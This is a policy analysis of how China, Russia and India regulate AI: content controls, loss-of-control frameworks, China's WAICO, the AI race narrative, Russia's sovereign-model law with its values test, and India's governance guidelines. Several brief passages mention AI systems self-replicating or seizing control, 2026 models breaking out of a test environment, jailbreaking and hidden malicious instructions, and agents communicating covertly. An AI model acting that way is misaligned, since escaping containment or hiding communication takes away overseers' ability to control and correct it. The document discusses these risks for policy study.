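The labelling rule is the easiest to defend as protection against misuse, but it has a gap. A provider may supply material without a visible label if the user asks and accepts responsibility, and the provider must then keep a record for at least six months. The record helps police trace a fraudster afterwards but does little to prevent the fraud.

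In December 2025 the CAC also proposed rules for chatbots that imitate human companions. The draft would require a human to take over the conversation when a user mentions suicide. This would protect people from a real harm that is unrelated to ideology or loss of control.

### From a framework to a test

Loss of control features much more in China's voluntary guidance. A national standards committee published the first AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024. It raised the possibility that future systems would acquire outside resources, replicate themselves and try to take control from people. The revised version of September 2025 made preventing loss of control one of its principles, gave more attention to misuse involving nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and proposed grading risks by severity.

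The framework only states principles, but Chinese regulators often try out an idea in guidance before making it compulsory. They did roughly this with the security assessment, when technical guidance became the basis for a national standard. A future standard could turn the framework's passages on loss of control into tests with pass marks.

In July 2026, Xi spoke of loss-of-control risks specific to AI at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a DigiChina forum of specialists hosted by Stanford University, identifies this as the first time he is known to have done so. The forum doubts that Chinese leaders mean the same thing by loss of control as AI safety researchers do. Xi distinguished "inherent" from "secondary" risks, which could reflect concern about flaws in model design, but the 2025 framework uses the same terms, so he may have been repeating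 official vocabulary. An essay in the Party's main theory journal the day before his speech used a broader idea of human control, which includes preserving people's judgement and power in an age of AI.

Some Chinese institutions test for dangerous capabilities. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published evaluations covering cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, deception and self-replication. It reported that no model had crossed its red lines. China also has a counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association, but it is a network of existing research bodies, not a regulator that can block a model's release.

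In 2026, American and British government testers supplied some of the most visible public evidence about the best Chinese models. Veronika Blablová writes in CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection of comments from a Central European institute of Asian studies, that some leading Chinese models are still easier to jailbreak, or trick into ignoring their safeguards, than comparable Western ones. This suggests that a model can pass a strict assessment of its ordinary answers and still be poorly protected against someone determined to misuse it.

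### How much of this is safety?

China's government talks about sovereignty and leadership while regulating its own companies strictly, so talk of national leadership doesn't necessarily remove regulation. Chinese developers need official approval before they offer a chatbot to the public. The United States requires no such approval, and in January 2025 it stopped requiring developers to send the federal government their safety test results.

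But by the definition used here, most of the Chinese regime controls content. Labelling and parts of the assessment count as protection against misuse. For loss of control, China has principles, some voluntary testing and one clause on ethics review. This puts it low on the ladder of commitments for the danger that most worries safety researchers.

The Interim Measures exempt companies and institutes that develop a model without offering it to the public, so a developer can train a powerful system and use it internally without registering it. The OpenAI models that broke out in 2026 were in a test environment, not a public product. If the same thing happened in a Chinese laboratory, a check at public release would come too late.

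Sovereignty framing also does not seem to have produced the strict rules. In 2018, well before ChatGPT, the CAC already required security assessments of online services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, and it later applied the same category to generative AI. The Party would probably have controlled what chatbots say even if China had been willing to buy foreign ones.

Economic interests also softened the rules. The CAC's draft of April 2023 would have required providers to guarantee that their training data were true and accurate, and to retrain a model within three months if it produced forbidden content. The final version required only effective steps to improve the data, dropped the deadline and added the exemption for research. Chinese officials, like American ones, weaken AI rules for the sake of growth, but they have kept the controls on political content.

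### Sovereignty and the new organisation in Shanghai

China's largest international proposal is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang suggested it in July 2025, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on July 16, 2026. Another eight had joined by August, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) by SESEC, a European standards office in China. The members include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, South Africa and Serbia. By a Chinese estimate, they cover nearly half the world's population and territory. China is the only member that trains models close to the frontier.

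Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, goes through the WAICO agreement article by article. WAICO has four purposes: to make human-centred AI available to all, to expand cooperation, to narrow the gap between countries that have AI and those that don't, and to address risks together. Its functions include matching suppliers with customers, training, aligning national rules and technical standards, and supporting open-source AI. It covers only civilian AI. Nothing Magliveras lists would let WAICO inspect a developer or test a model before release.

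The agreement takes effect after three countries ratify it. China was the first to approve it, in early November, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026), which reported that WAICO had 38 founding members by then. Russia's was the second known approval, according to *俄罗斯政府已批准关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定* (2026), a Chinese-language report from the Russian state news agency Sputnik. The Russian government published its acceptance on November 18 and told its foreign ministry to notify Beijing. With those two approvals, the agreement needed one more to take effect.

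The low threshold means the organisation could start with only three members, and two of them could then meet and decide everything. Its Council tries to decide by consensus. If that fails, a decision needs two-thirds of the members present and voting, and a quorum is two-thirds of all members. Magliveras says one vote could be enough, but that would be true only if the other member present abstained. If all 38 ratify, a quorum would be 26 members, and 18 votes could carry a decision.

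These texts repeatedly invoke respect for national sovereignty, for several purposes. The 2023 initiative demands that suppliers obey local law, which lets every government impose its own rules on content. It also opposes exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI development, an argument plainly aimed at American export controls. SESEC reports that WAICO's principles pair national sovereignty with "civilizational diversity", a pairing that joins the particular and universal senses of civilization.

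Michael Caster of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 argues in the CEIAS collection that in practice this means deferring to state control of information. The criticism is fair for members that already censor. But WAICO can have an effect even without exporting censorship, because training courses, standards and cheap Chinese models can spread Chinese practice without anyone voting for it. Blablová expects norms to spread more through these channels than through documents, and for now sees WAICO as a way to group projects that China was already running with individual countries.

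Sovereignty is a more serious obstacle to safety if states use it as a reason to refuse inspection. They don't have to, since states already accept inspections of their nuclear plants and remain sovereign. A promise to control frontier models would mean little unless outsiders could check some of what happens inside Chinese and American companies, but China's proposals are much more specific about sharing technology than about checking it. Still, China signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in 2023, so its leaders don't object to discussing frontier risks with Western governments.

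António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, attended the signing and described WAICO as a "natural development" of the 2023 initiative. "Every nation needs a seat at the table," he said, according to Xinhua. That is a strong argument for including poorer countries, which have had little say over a technology that will affect them. It would be stronger if the companies building that technology were accountable to the countries taking part.

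### Is China racing at all?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Stephen Cave warned about race rhetoric in 2018. Ó hÉigeartaigh's later essay, "The Most Dangerous Fiction", goes further, concluding that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026).

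A passage reproduced in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) argues that a race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win. It contends that the stronger versions of the race story come almost entirely from the West and don't match how people in China describe AI development. Many of those who promote the story, it adds, gain from it through investment or lighter regulation. The passage describes the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people at most mental work, as real but mainly between American companies.

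Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, based on research that its author did with Ó hÉigeartaigh and others, traces the story of an AI race with China through newspaper advertisements, industry papers and congressional hearings. One example is an essay against AI safety regulation by the investor Marc Andreessen, who called Chinese dominance the greatest risk of AI.

A claim can be true whatever the motive behind it, so what Chinese officials plan and do matters more. Their planning documents support much of the argument. The 2017 targets and the "commanding heights" of 2025 are both about research, industry and applications. In August 2025 the State Council set a goal for new AI devices and agents to reach more than 70 per cent adoption by 2027. This ambition to put AI into factories, phones and public offices could succeed without superintelligence.

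Rendall and colleagues add that China isn't visibly trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, and that neither country has shown the secrecy and controls of the nuclear arms race. They also note that the US government has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, for example by allowing Nvidia to ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government that believed it was in a race to superintelligence would be unlikely to do this.

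The documents also contain evidence against the claim that China treats AI as ordinary commerce. In April 2023 the Politburo asked officials to take seriously the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*, a term that can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive said the company's eventual aim was superintelligence. *The three main doctrines* cites a Bank of China announcement of 1 trillion yuan in investment and a Reuters report that Beijing had told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States. The travel advice in particular weakens the claim.

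A government that wanted to win a race to superintelligence might well keep that secret. But such a project would need enormous numbers of chips, which China lacks. It also seems unlikely that a government hiding such a project would encourage its companies to give away their best models. Alicia García Herrero, an economist writing for CEIAS, sees open models as China's way to become the world's default supplier. She warns that the strategy leaves Chinese companies with little profit to finance further competition.

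On balance, the evidence supports Ó hÉigeartaigh's view on superintelligence but not on competition in general. China has openly sought to lead the world in AI for nine years, and a contest for markets, chips and influence can also put pressure on safety. Rendall and colleagues fear that the story of a race could draw China into a real one.

Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument weakens the fear that Beijing would accept any risk to be first. But China's speed matters more for American policy than its motives, since a company that follows for purely commercial reasons can still overtake a leader that waits too long. The argument does make an agreement look more achievable, because a government that isn't staking everything on superintelligence gives up less by promising to hold back. Rendall and colleagues think joint safety research could succeed even if wider limits fail, since it would make whoever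 builds superintelligence first more likely to know how to control it.

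## What did Russia's demand for AI with traditional values do to its safety rules?

Like China, Russia aimed to rank among the leading AI powers by 2030, but it has far less money and hardware. Vladimir Putin approved the first national AI strategy by decree in October 2019. *Russia's securitised approach to AI sovereignty* (Ignatov and Kerimi, 2025) describes the strategy's aims as training more specialists and bringing algorithms into healthcare, education and transport. Much of this resembled other countries' strategies of the time.

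### From leadership to traditional values

The language of traditional values came from outside AI policy. In November 2022, nine months into the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Putin signed Decree 809 on preserving "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values". These include patriotism, service to the Fatherland, a strong family and historical memory, but also life, dignity, mercy and human rights. According to the Atlantic Council's *Russia wants to sell ‘sovereign AI’ abroad. Here’s what it’s really selling* (2026), the decree named the United States and other "unfriendly countries" as threats to these values.

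Putin revised Russia's AI strategy in February 2024, after sanctions had cut the country off from much Western technology. Officials then began to talk about AI models in terms of values. The Moscow Times' *Russia and Belarus to Develop AI Rooted in 'Traditional Values'* (2025) reports that Sergei Glazyev, secretary of the two countries' Union State, announced a plan for a joint "sovereign AI system". He warned that American and Chinese models could manipulate young people. Three months later, Putin linked sovereign models to Russian culture and traditional values.

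In *The rise of AI sovereignty*, Asmolov (2026) found three frames in Putin's public statements: AI as a tool of power and domination, Western AI as a cultural threat, and AI as a way to make the state more efficient. Asmolov thinks these frames extend the logic of Cold War nuclear competition, in which security and survival come before ethics or rights.

Each frame suggests a different policy. A government that wants power will subsidise its AI companies, one that fears foreign culture will check models' output, and one that wants efficient offices will use models in them. Russia's 2026 AI law does some of each. But none of the frames gives officials much reason to ask whether a model could help someone make a pathogen, or act in ways its operators can't stop.

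Asmolov also argues that the frames are a form of "reflexive control", a Soviet idea of shaping an adversary's perceptions so that he acts as you want. He thinks Russia's talk of AI sovereignty pushes debates in other countries towards security and state control. That is harder to establish, because we can't tell from one president's statements whom they persuaded, and Canada and Singapore had their own reasons to worry about foreign models.

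### How the bill lost most of its duties

In early 2025 Russia still had no law on language models. On March 18, 2026, the Ministry of Digital Development published a draft law that tried to cover the whole field. *Russia's AI Law Puts Control Ahead of Capability* (Kuteynikov and Popovets, 2026) describes its provisions on individual rights, governance structure, intellectual property, and the duties of everyone from a model's provider to the companies deploying it. The law firm KKMP counted four roles in the draft, each with its own duties: model developer, system operator, service owner and user.

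The draft also required loyalty to traditional values. T-invariant's *Punished for a Prompt*, a critical article, explains that developers of sovereign models would have had to fine-tune them (train them further on chosen examples) to ensure "security" and reinforce those values.

Lawyers, businesses and even organisations linked to the government criticised the draft. Kuteynikov and Popovets write that several interest groups seemed to have written different parts independently, and that the draft gave officials many new powers without settling the industry's legal problems. The Presidential Council on civil legislation objected that some provisions contradicted the Civil Code and undermined copyright, according to Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

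By June the drafters had replaced it with a bill of 13 articles on large models and state support for their developers. www1.ru's *AI Law "Lost its Teeth"* (2026) reports that the drafters had dropped compulsory labelling and postponed the rules on liability. They also dropped a ban on cross-border AI services and a category of "trusted models", but kept the requirement to respect traditional values.

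Parliament then moved very fast. Digital Policy Alert's *Federation Council adopted Bill on Supporting the Development of Artificial Intelligence Technologies* (2026) dates the bill's deliberation from June 25. Meduza's *Russia’s State Duma passes law regulating AI* (2026) reports that the State Duma held the first reading on July 7 and the other two on July 8. The upper house approved the bill on July 17, and Putin signed it on July 26. The Duma's speaker, Vyacheslav Volodin, said the government would fill in the rules through by-laws to avoid losing time, according to the Russian software site linux.org.ru (2026).

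| Date | What changes |
|---|---|
| September 1, 2026 | Most of the law takes effect, including its definitions and the government's powers |
| March 1, 2027 | Rules on sovereign and national models, developers' duties, labelling and the use of copyrighted works begin |
| September 1, 2032 | The exemption ends for existing systems that keep their data in Russia |

### What makes a model sovereign

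The law creates two kinds of privileged model, "sovereign" and "national". Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026) lists the criteria, most of which apply to both.

| | Sovereign model | National model |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Russian company in which the state or Russian citizens without a second nationality control over half the votes | Same |
| Location | Answers and data stay in Russian-owned data centres in Russia | Same |
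| Foreign components | None, and the developer must be able to reproduce the whole development process | Allowed under an open-source licence, if a Russian developer controls the model's essential characteristics |
| Values | Conforms with Russian law and traditional values | Same |

The ownership rule allows a foreign partner to hold just under half the votes. The rule on components matters more, because most Russian models depend on Chinese ones. Kuteynikov and Popovets report that Yandex built YandexGPT 5 Pro with the weights of Qwen, a Chinese open model, and that T-Bank and the telecoms company MTS also build on Qwen. Sber, the state-controlled bank, says it trains its GigaChat models from scratch, though its engineers say the models' architecture is based on that of China's DeepSeek. In June the Russian security site SecurityLab (2026) therefore expected Sber to fit the sovereign category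 and Yandex the national one.

Glazyev had warned of manipulation by Chinese models as well as American ones, but the law lets a Russian company adapt a Chinese model and apply to have it recognized as a carrier of Russian values.

Developers with either status can get state support, preference in public procurement and access to government data. They may also train on copyrighted works without permission if they obtained the copies lawfully or the works are freely accessible. The government can reserve state systems and other sensitive fields for their models.

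### The values test

The law requires the check on values but doesn't say how to carry it out. The Ministry of Digital Development is drafting the procedure with the FSB (the domestic security service) and FSTEC (the agency for technical security and export control). The business newspaper *Vedomosti* described the plan in August, and SecurityLab summarised it.

A developer would first check its own model using a common risk-based method. It would then apply for the status and disclose the model's architecture, company details, and the filters that block forbidden questions and answers. An accredited laboratory would review the results, test the model's answers against special benchmarks, and try to get past its safeguards with malicious instructions hidden in the input. The laboratory would report to a government commission, and the ministry would make the final decision. The FSB and FSTEC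 would separately check the security of models meant for government systems.

The examiners plan to use the list of values in Decree 809 rather than write a new one. Turning that list into a test is difficult because nobody has settled how to measure values such as justice or historical memory in a model. Experts interviewed by *Vedomosti* want a fixed set of questions, reproducible results and a new test whenever the developer updates the model. The weekly *Argumenty Nedeli* (2026) reports that Yandex has presented the government with a concept for the benchmark, so the company is helping to design a test that its own models may well have to take.

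On November 4, the news agency Tatar-inform (2026) reported that Alexander Zhuravsky, an official in Putin's administration, had said the law must require AI to match traditional values. Putin had signed such a law three months earlier, and officials were still drafting the by-laws in October. Zhuravsky may have wanted a broader requirement, because the signed law lets developers skip the test if they don't seek either status.

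The largest Russian developers already filter their models, so *Sovereign Intelligence*, a Ukrainian analysis, overstates what is new when it claims that the law turns AI into an "automated ideological censor". The Atlantic Council cites a 2025 study that found GigaChat and YandexGPT often refused to answer sensitive queries. The test could still make these models stricter, because a developer that doesn't know what the pass mark will be has good reason to block too much.

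Parts of the plan would be useful for safety. A laboratory that can trick a model into giving a forbidden answer about Crimea could use the same methods to test whether it gives instructions for making a weapon. Checks for compliance with Russian law might catch some of these instructions, since some are presumably illegal. But the reported plan includes no tests for dangerous capabilities or loss of control, so for now it counts as content control.

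### What the law does about serious harm

The law covers "large foundation models", meaning general-purpose models with at least 1 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The EU instead classifies models by the amount of computation used to train them. The European Commission treats 10²³ operations as a sign that a model is general-purpose, and presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk.

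A common rule of thumb is that training takes about 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens needs about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations, which is roughly 1/800 of the lower EU threshold and 1/80,000 of the higher one. A model with 32 billion parameters, the size of the Qwen model that Yandex used, would need about 1.9 × 10²⁴ operations if its developer trained it on 10 trillion tokens. That is above the lower threshold but only about a fifth of the higher one.

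The Russian threshold therefore covers many models that are far from the frontier. The Russian law is not necessarily stricter than the EU's, because crossing the EU's higher threshold brings duties to assess and reduce risk, while crossing the Russian one only brings a model within the law. The Russian security duties apply only to developers of sovereign and national models. The developer of a much more powerful model could avoid them by not seeking either status, but it would lose state support.

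Denuo and Pepeliaev Group list the same three duties for developers with a status. They must take organisational and technical measures to secure the model, set rules for operating it, and keep technical documentation.

| Danger | What the law provides | What neither firm's summary includes |
|---|---|---|
| Severe misuse | Unspecified measures to secure the model | Tests of whether it helps with weapons or cyberattacks |
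| Accidents | Operating restrictions and a record of the model's limitations | Incident reports, or rules on who is liable |
| Loss of control | A procedure for taking the model out of service | Tests for deception or self-replication, or a power to stop a release |
| Fake images and recordings | Users may add a label, and large platforms must let them | A duty to label |

Xinhua's *Russia passes AI law establishing legal framework for foundation models* (2026) reports that labels are compulsory, but both law firms read the law as making them optional.

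The law comes closest to addressing loss of control in its procedure for taking a model out of service. This procedure could be valuable if a by-law required developers to show that they can shut a model down. At present it might involve only telling customers when an old version will be withdrawn.

The two firms also translate the documentation requirement differently. Denuo says the documentation must allow an assessment of "information security", whereas Pepeliaev Group says it must allow someone to judge whether the model is "safe to use". The difference probably comes from *bezopasnost*, the Russian word for both safety and security. With the FSB and FSTEC involved, officials may well choose the narrower meaning, information security.

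Some of the missing rules may return elsewhere. In October the government newspaper *Rossiyskaya Gazeta* (2026) reported that experts had proposed a separate draft law on the safe use of AI systems. It would set requirements for makers and operators, protect users and establish liability for errors.

### Did traditional values push safety out?

The March draft already included traditional values alongside the rights and duties that the drafters later removed, so a change in language can't explain the removal.

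The draft's poor quality partly explains this. The Codification Council had specific legal objections, and a confused liability rule could have done more harm than no rule. But these flaws were a reason to repair the rule, and the government instead chose to pass a shorter law within weeks.

Industry interests explain the omissions better. Sber, Yandex, T-Bank and MTS gained free training data and the prospect of protected markets, and escaped the detailed liability rules. They all depend on state licences, contracts and goodwill, so Kuteynikov and Popovets describe the result as a bargain in which companies accept control in return for support. Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko told the state broadcaster Vesti (2026) that the law "introduces no bans". He added that supporting Russian AI through competition and sound regulation was necessary to win the global technology race, a leadership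 framing that comes fairly close to the race argument.

Russia allows national models to contain foreign components because it depends on China, and a strict ban would have left Sber with little domestic competition. That dependence explains much less about Russia's safety rules, since Yandex could test a model built on China's Qwen for dangerous capabilities as well as for patriotism.

Russia's lag behind the leading AI developers may also have made these dangers seem remote. Its models don't appear in international rankings and are well outside the top ten in Russian-language ones. In a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, the economist Kiselev (2026) calls a Russian OpenAI "a pipe dream" as long as the country's elites can stop innovators from displacing them. But this lag also made strict duties on frontier models easier to impose, and Russia didn't impose them.

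None of these explanations accounts very well for why the drafters kept the test of a model's values. The test takes a company time and exposes the model's design to the security services, so a government that only wanted to spare its industry might have cut it too. The drafters' decision to keep it is the best evidence that civilizational language affected the law. The evidence is not conclusive, because the test burdens only companies that want the benefits, whereas liability could have applied to all of them.

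Ignatov and Kerimi's broader explanation is that Russia's leaders treat AI as a matter of national security and give the security services wide powers over it. The FSB's role in the values test fits this well, as does a series of articles in which Russian officers treat shaping people's worldview as a military task. Small Wars Journal (2026) sums this up as "traditional values as armor, not culture".

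Russia's safety commitments have grown in some respects since early 2025, when its AI developers had no duties specific to large models. From March 2027, some developers will have three such duties. Compared with the March draft, the law covers fewer companies and leaves liability unsettled, though it isn't clear that the draft would have worked.

### Selling sovereignty abroad

Russia also wants to export its models. According to the Atlantic Council, Article 2 of the law lists promotion abroad among its purposes, Article 7 lets developers who receive support export their models, and Article 12 makes promotion part of Russia's international AI policy. In June 2026 Sber's first deputy chief executive, Alexander Vedyakhin, said the bank was looking to countries in Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania that want their own AI but can't afford to build it. He admitted that the first systems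 might be slower and less advanced than the best foreign ones, but said they would be cheaper and easier to adapt.

That could be a reasonable offer for a poor country with few specialists, but it is doubtful that Russia can deliver much. In 2024 its imports of graphics processors and other AI chips were 84 per cent below their level before the 2022 invasion, though the figure leaves out some shipments through third countries. In May 2026 Sber was looking for Chinese chips to run GigaChat.

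The Atlantic Council's main concern is what a buyer would control. The law doesn't specify whether a foreign government would get a copy of the model to run and change on its own machines, or only access to a service in Russia. It also doesn't specify who would manage updates and content filters, or who could suspend the service. A buyer might also want the filters to suppress its own opposition.

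The same uncertainty affects safety. A government with its own copy of the model could hire evaluators to test it and refuse an update that made it worse. A government with only access could prompt the model but would have to trust a Russian company about everything else. In Russia, a model qualifies as sovereign partly because it runs in Russian-owned data centres on Russian soil, so a foreign government that used it on those terms would depend on Moscow.

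## Does India's civilizational language bring its own approach to safety?

Indian leaders invoke civilization at least as readily as Russian ones. Prime Minister Narendra Modi and Foreign Minister Subrahmanyam Jaishankar often describe India as a civilizational state undergoing renewal, according to E-International Relations. India also funds sovereign AI models. But its main AI policy documents don't propose a values test, and they contain much less civilizational language than its politics does. India would be a likely place to find such a test if describing a country as a distinct civilization usually led to one.

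### Civilization in the speeches and the policy texts

NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, published India's first AI strategy in 2018 under the slogan "AI for All". The strategy focused on fields such as health, farming and education. In July 2026, Kirti Vardhan Singh, a junior foreign minister, told a UN meeting in Geneva that the strategy and India's newer guidelines both embody that slogan, according to IANS's *India remains committed to shape safe AI future* (2026).

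The IndiaAI Mission, the government's main AI programme, added sovereignty to the existing goal of development. It began in March 2024 with about 104 billion rupees in funding, according to the news article *India's AI governance guidelines*. Its stated aims include global leadership and "technological self-reliance".

A committee led by Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras wrote the main policy text, the *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), for the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology. The committee called its seven principles "sutras", a Sanskrit word for concise teachings. But it adapted them from a central bank report on AI in finance, and most, such as fairness and accountability, would fit in any country's strategy. None of the principles or recommendations mentions civilization. In the closest passages, the committee asks for AI that reflects "the value systems of the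 people" it serves, and for local data that would make models "culturally representative".

At the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Modi spoke of civilization in the universal sense. In the official text, PMINDIA's *PM's address at India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), he compared AI with the first sparks struck from stone, which became "the foundation of civilization". The summit's theme was a traditional-sounding phrase that he translated as welfare and happiness for all. He also presented a vision called MANAV, an acronym that spells a Hindi word for "human". The N stands for national sovereignty, which he explained as data belonging to those who generate it. Putin, by contrast, had argued that foreign models threaten how a nation thinks.

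The best case for a stronger reading is an E-International Relations essay, which argues that the government is aligning AI with a Hindu civilizational identity. It lists projects that digitise manuscripts and ancient sites, link AI with Ayurvedic medicine and build tools for Indian languages. These projects are real, and some clearly serve national pride. But scanning a manuscript doesn't restrict what a chatbot may say, and a speech tool for Odia would be useful even to a government with no views on civilization. The essay gives no example of a rule that makes a model conform to that identity.

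### Shared chips, public data and Indian languages

The programme's largest visible product is cheap computing. Joshi (2026) notes in *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* that it had gathered 38,000 graphics processors (GPUs) by early 2026, all supplied by American firms. Private companies own the chips and provide them at an average of about 115 rupees an hour, a little over a dollar, and the government subsidises researchers and start-ups that use them. AIKosh, a public platform for data and models, grew from 1,500 datasets in August 2025 to more than 9,500 in February 2026, according to the government's policy summary, the Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026).

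The models are meant to reach people poorly served by the leading foreign models. Joshi describes Sarvam, a government-supported initiative that covers 22 national languages, and names BharatGen as another large investment. Rural patients already use Sarvam's system over WhatsApp to get medical advice and book appointments. Nadkarni's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* (2026) reports that officials had identified proposals for 12 large and eight small sovereign models by July 2026. Another model family, Chariot-1, came out in November (IANS, *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission*, 2026).

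The scheme is still modest in scale. Nadkarni reports that the government has approved 9.3 million GPU-hours for 237 projects. If each chip did 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a good rate for an Nvidia H100, those hours would total about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations, only just above the level at which the EU presumes that a single model poses systemic risk. The scheme is therefore very unlikely to produce a frontier model soon, though a planned supercomputer with Emirati funding would add capacity.

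The state could pay up to a quarter of the first four start-ups' computing costs, with 40 per cent of that money given as grants and 60 per cent in exchange for shares. The government would then own part of the companies whose models its safety institute is supposed to test, which is a good reason to make that institute independent.

### Six kinds of risk and no new law

Ravindran's committee sorted the dangers of AI into six groups: malicious use, discrimination, lack of transparency, systemic risk, loss of control and threats to national security. Readers who know the European rules could misread some of these labels. The committee used "systemic risk" to mean disruption from concentrated markets or geopolitical instability, whereas the EU uses the term for dangers from very capable models.

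In a short section on loss of control, the committee wanted people to be able to review and override AI at critical points. Where systems act too fast for that, as in automated share trading, it suggested circuit breakers and other automatic limits. It also warned that AI agents might develop covert ways to communicate with one another. This is more than the text of Russia's AI law provides, but the committee didn't recommend any particular test for deception or self-replication, and its examples of malicious use are mostly fakes and attacks on data.

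The committee concluded that a separate AI law "is not needed given the current assessment of risks". It preferred voluntary codes and a national database of AI incidents that companies could report to without fear of penalties. It also advised regulators to avoid compulsory approvals or licences unless necessary. One of the sutras, "Innovation over Restraint", puts responsible innovation ahead of caution when other things are equal. That condition leaves some room to put caution first when a system could kill people.

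Existing law binds companies in some areas. The *India AI Regulatory Tracker* (2026), compiled by the Indian law firm AZB & Partners, separates binding rules from advice as of July 1, 2026.

| Measure | Force | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Rules on synthetic media (February 2026) | Binding on online platforms | Labels on realistic fakes, and fast removal of unlawful ones |
| Securities regulations (February 2025) | Binding on financial firms | Liability to investors for the AI output a firm relies on |
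| Governance Guidelines (November 2025) | Advisory | All six kinds of risk |
| Cybersecurity guidance (May 2026) | Advisory | Hacking with the help of advanced AI |
| Second amendment to the platform rules | Draft | Would oblige platforms to follow the ministry's advisories |

The rules on synthetic media are the strictest. Platforms must take technical steps to stop users from making unlawful fakes, and large social networks must ask users whether an upload is synthetic and check the answer. A platform has three hours to remove unlawful material after an order from the government or a court, and two hours for some sensitive content such as intimate deepfakes. A platform that fails to comply can lose its legal immunity for what users post.

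These rules address a real harm that women suffer most. But a platform with three hours to decide will probably remove some lawful posts to be safe. The draft amendment would go further and give the government powers over ordinary users' posts about news and current affairs. That is control of content, though the officials' case for it doesn't depend on claims about civilization.

Officials also favour what they call a "techno-legal" approach, in which software enforces legal rules. One example is DEPA, a system that releases a person's data to an AI developer only with a digital record of consent. The ministry launched a handbook for it in October 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Govt rolls out data-sharing framework to boost AI training while protecting privacy* (2026). DEPA may well protect privacy, but the committee acknowledged that it has little to do with what a model does after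 training.

### The Safety Institute that still needs constituting

The government announced the IndiaAI Safety Institute in January 2025. IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025) describes a "hub and spoke" design, in which universities and companies carry out the projects and a small centre coordinates them. The committee wanted the institute to test AI systems, draft standards and represent India in the international network of safety institutes, and asked for "adequate resources" without naming a sum.

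By October 2025 the government had chosen five of the more than 400 proposals it received in a second round of funding for safety projects, according to the Press Information Bureau (2025). By July 2026 it was supporting 13 projects in all, on subjects such as bias, privacy, deepfake detection and risk assessment.

Official accounts differ on whether the institute exists yet. In March 2026 the government magazine New India Samachar (2026) described it as already at work. In October Sudeep Shrivastava, the IndiaAI Mission's chief operating officer, said the number of projects would grow after the institute's "formal constitution", as reported in Business Standard's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026). The projects are evidence of some real work, but research grants can't do everything a testing body can, and 20 months is a long time to leave such a body without a settled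 legal form.

### The case for defining safety locally

The committee wanted India to assess risks from evidence of harm in India. One of its examples concerns prenatal tests, which Indian law restricts because some families use them to abort girls. The committee asked for a review of that law because an AI model that reads medical scans could reveal the sex of a foetus, a risk that testers in London or San Francisco might never think to check for.

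Language is another reason India may need its own approach to safety. If a patient describes symptoms in Bhojpuri and the system misunderstands, a polite and confident answer can still be dangerous. A model may also refuse a harmful request in English but comply with it in Tamil because its developer tested it mainly in English. Better Indian-language data should help with the first problem but not necessarily the second, since a model fluent in Tamil can also give clearer instructions to someone who means harm.

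Test results would settle much of this, but India has been slow to produce the tools for getting them. Mayank Vatsa, a professor at IIT Jodhpur, complained at the same conference as Shrivastava that the country had not produced "a single AI safety benchmark". That may be an overstatement if academic datasets on bias count. A simple experiment would be to put the same few hundred dangerous requests to each model in English and in all 22 languages and compare how often it refuses. Testers could include American and Chinese models as well as Indian ones, and foreign developers would have reason to want the results.

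The Hindustan Times opinion article *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026) adds the political argument that if India waits, others will decide what AI safety means for the developing world. That seems right, and it is a reason to do the tests rather than to adopt any particular definition.

### What local evidence can miss

A policy that waits for evidence of harm works well for frequent harms such as deepfakes, because officials can count complaints, change a rule and count again. With a rare harm, the first incident in the database could already be a catastrophe. The Lokmat Times reports that Nasscom, India's technology industry body, praised the Guidelines for learning from actual incidents and not regulating "hypothetical harms". By that standard, the harm from a model that can help make a pathogen is hypothetical until somebody uses the model to make one.

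Defenders of the Indian approach can answer that a country with no frontier developer should assign its few experts to the harms it already faces. A focus on local evidence can still include larger dangers. CeRAI, a research centre at IIT Madras, recommends classifying risks using data and actual cases, and it includes loss of control and national security among those risks.

Frontier risks reach India no matter who trains the models. After Anthropic's Mythos found thousands of software flaws, India's securities regulator issued an advisory that named the model and set up a task force on AI-related cyber risks. The national cyber response agency told organisations to patch critical flaws within hours. Both agencies reacted quickly, within weeks, but they could only advise Indian firms on how to defend themselves and had no part in deciding who got access to Mythos.

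### Why the government changed its mind

India has gone back and forth on AI law. In April 2023 the government told Parliament it was not considering an AI law. In March 2024 it told companies to get its permission before deploying certain models, then withdrew the advisory after sharp criticism, according to Carnegie India (2024). It issued a milder version two weeks after the first. In November 2025 the committee said no separate law was needed, a view Nasscom called a "near-verbatim" reflection of its own.

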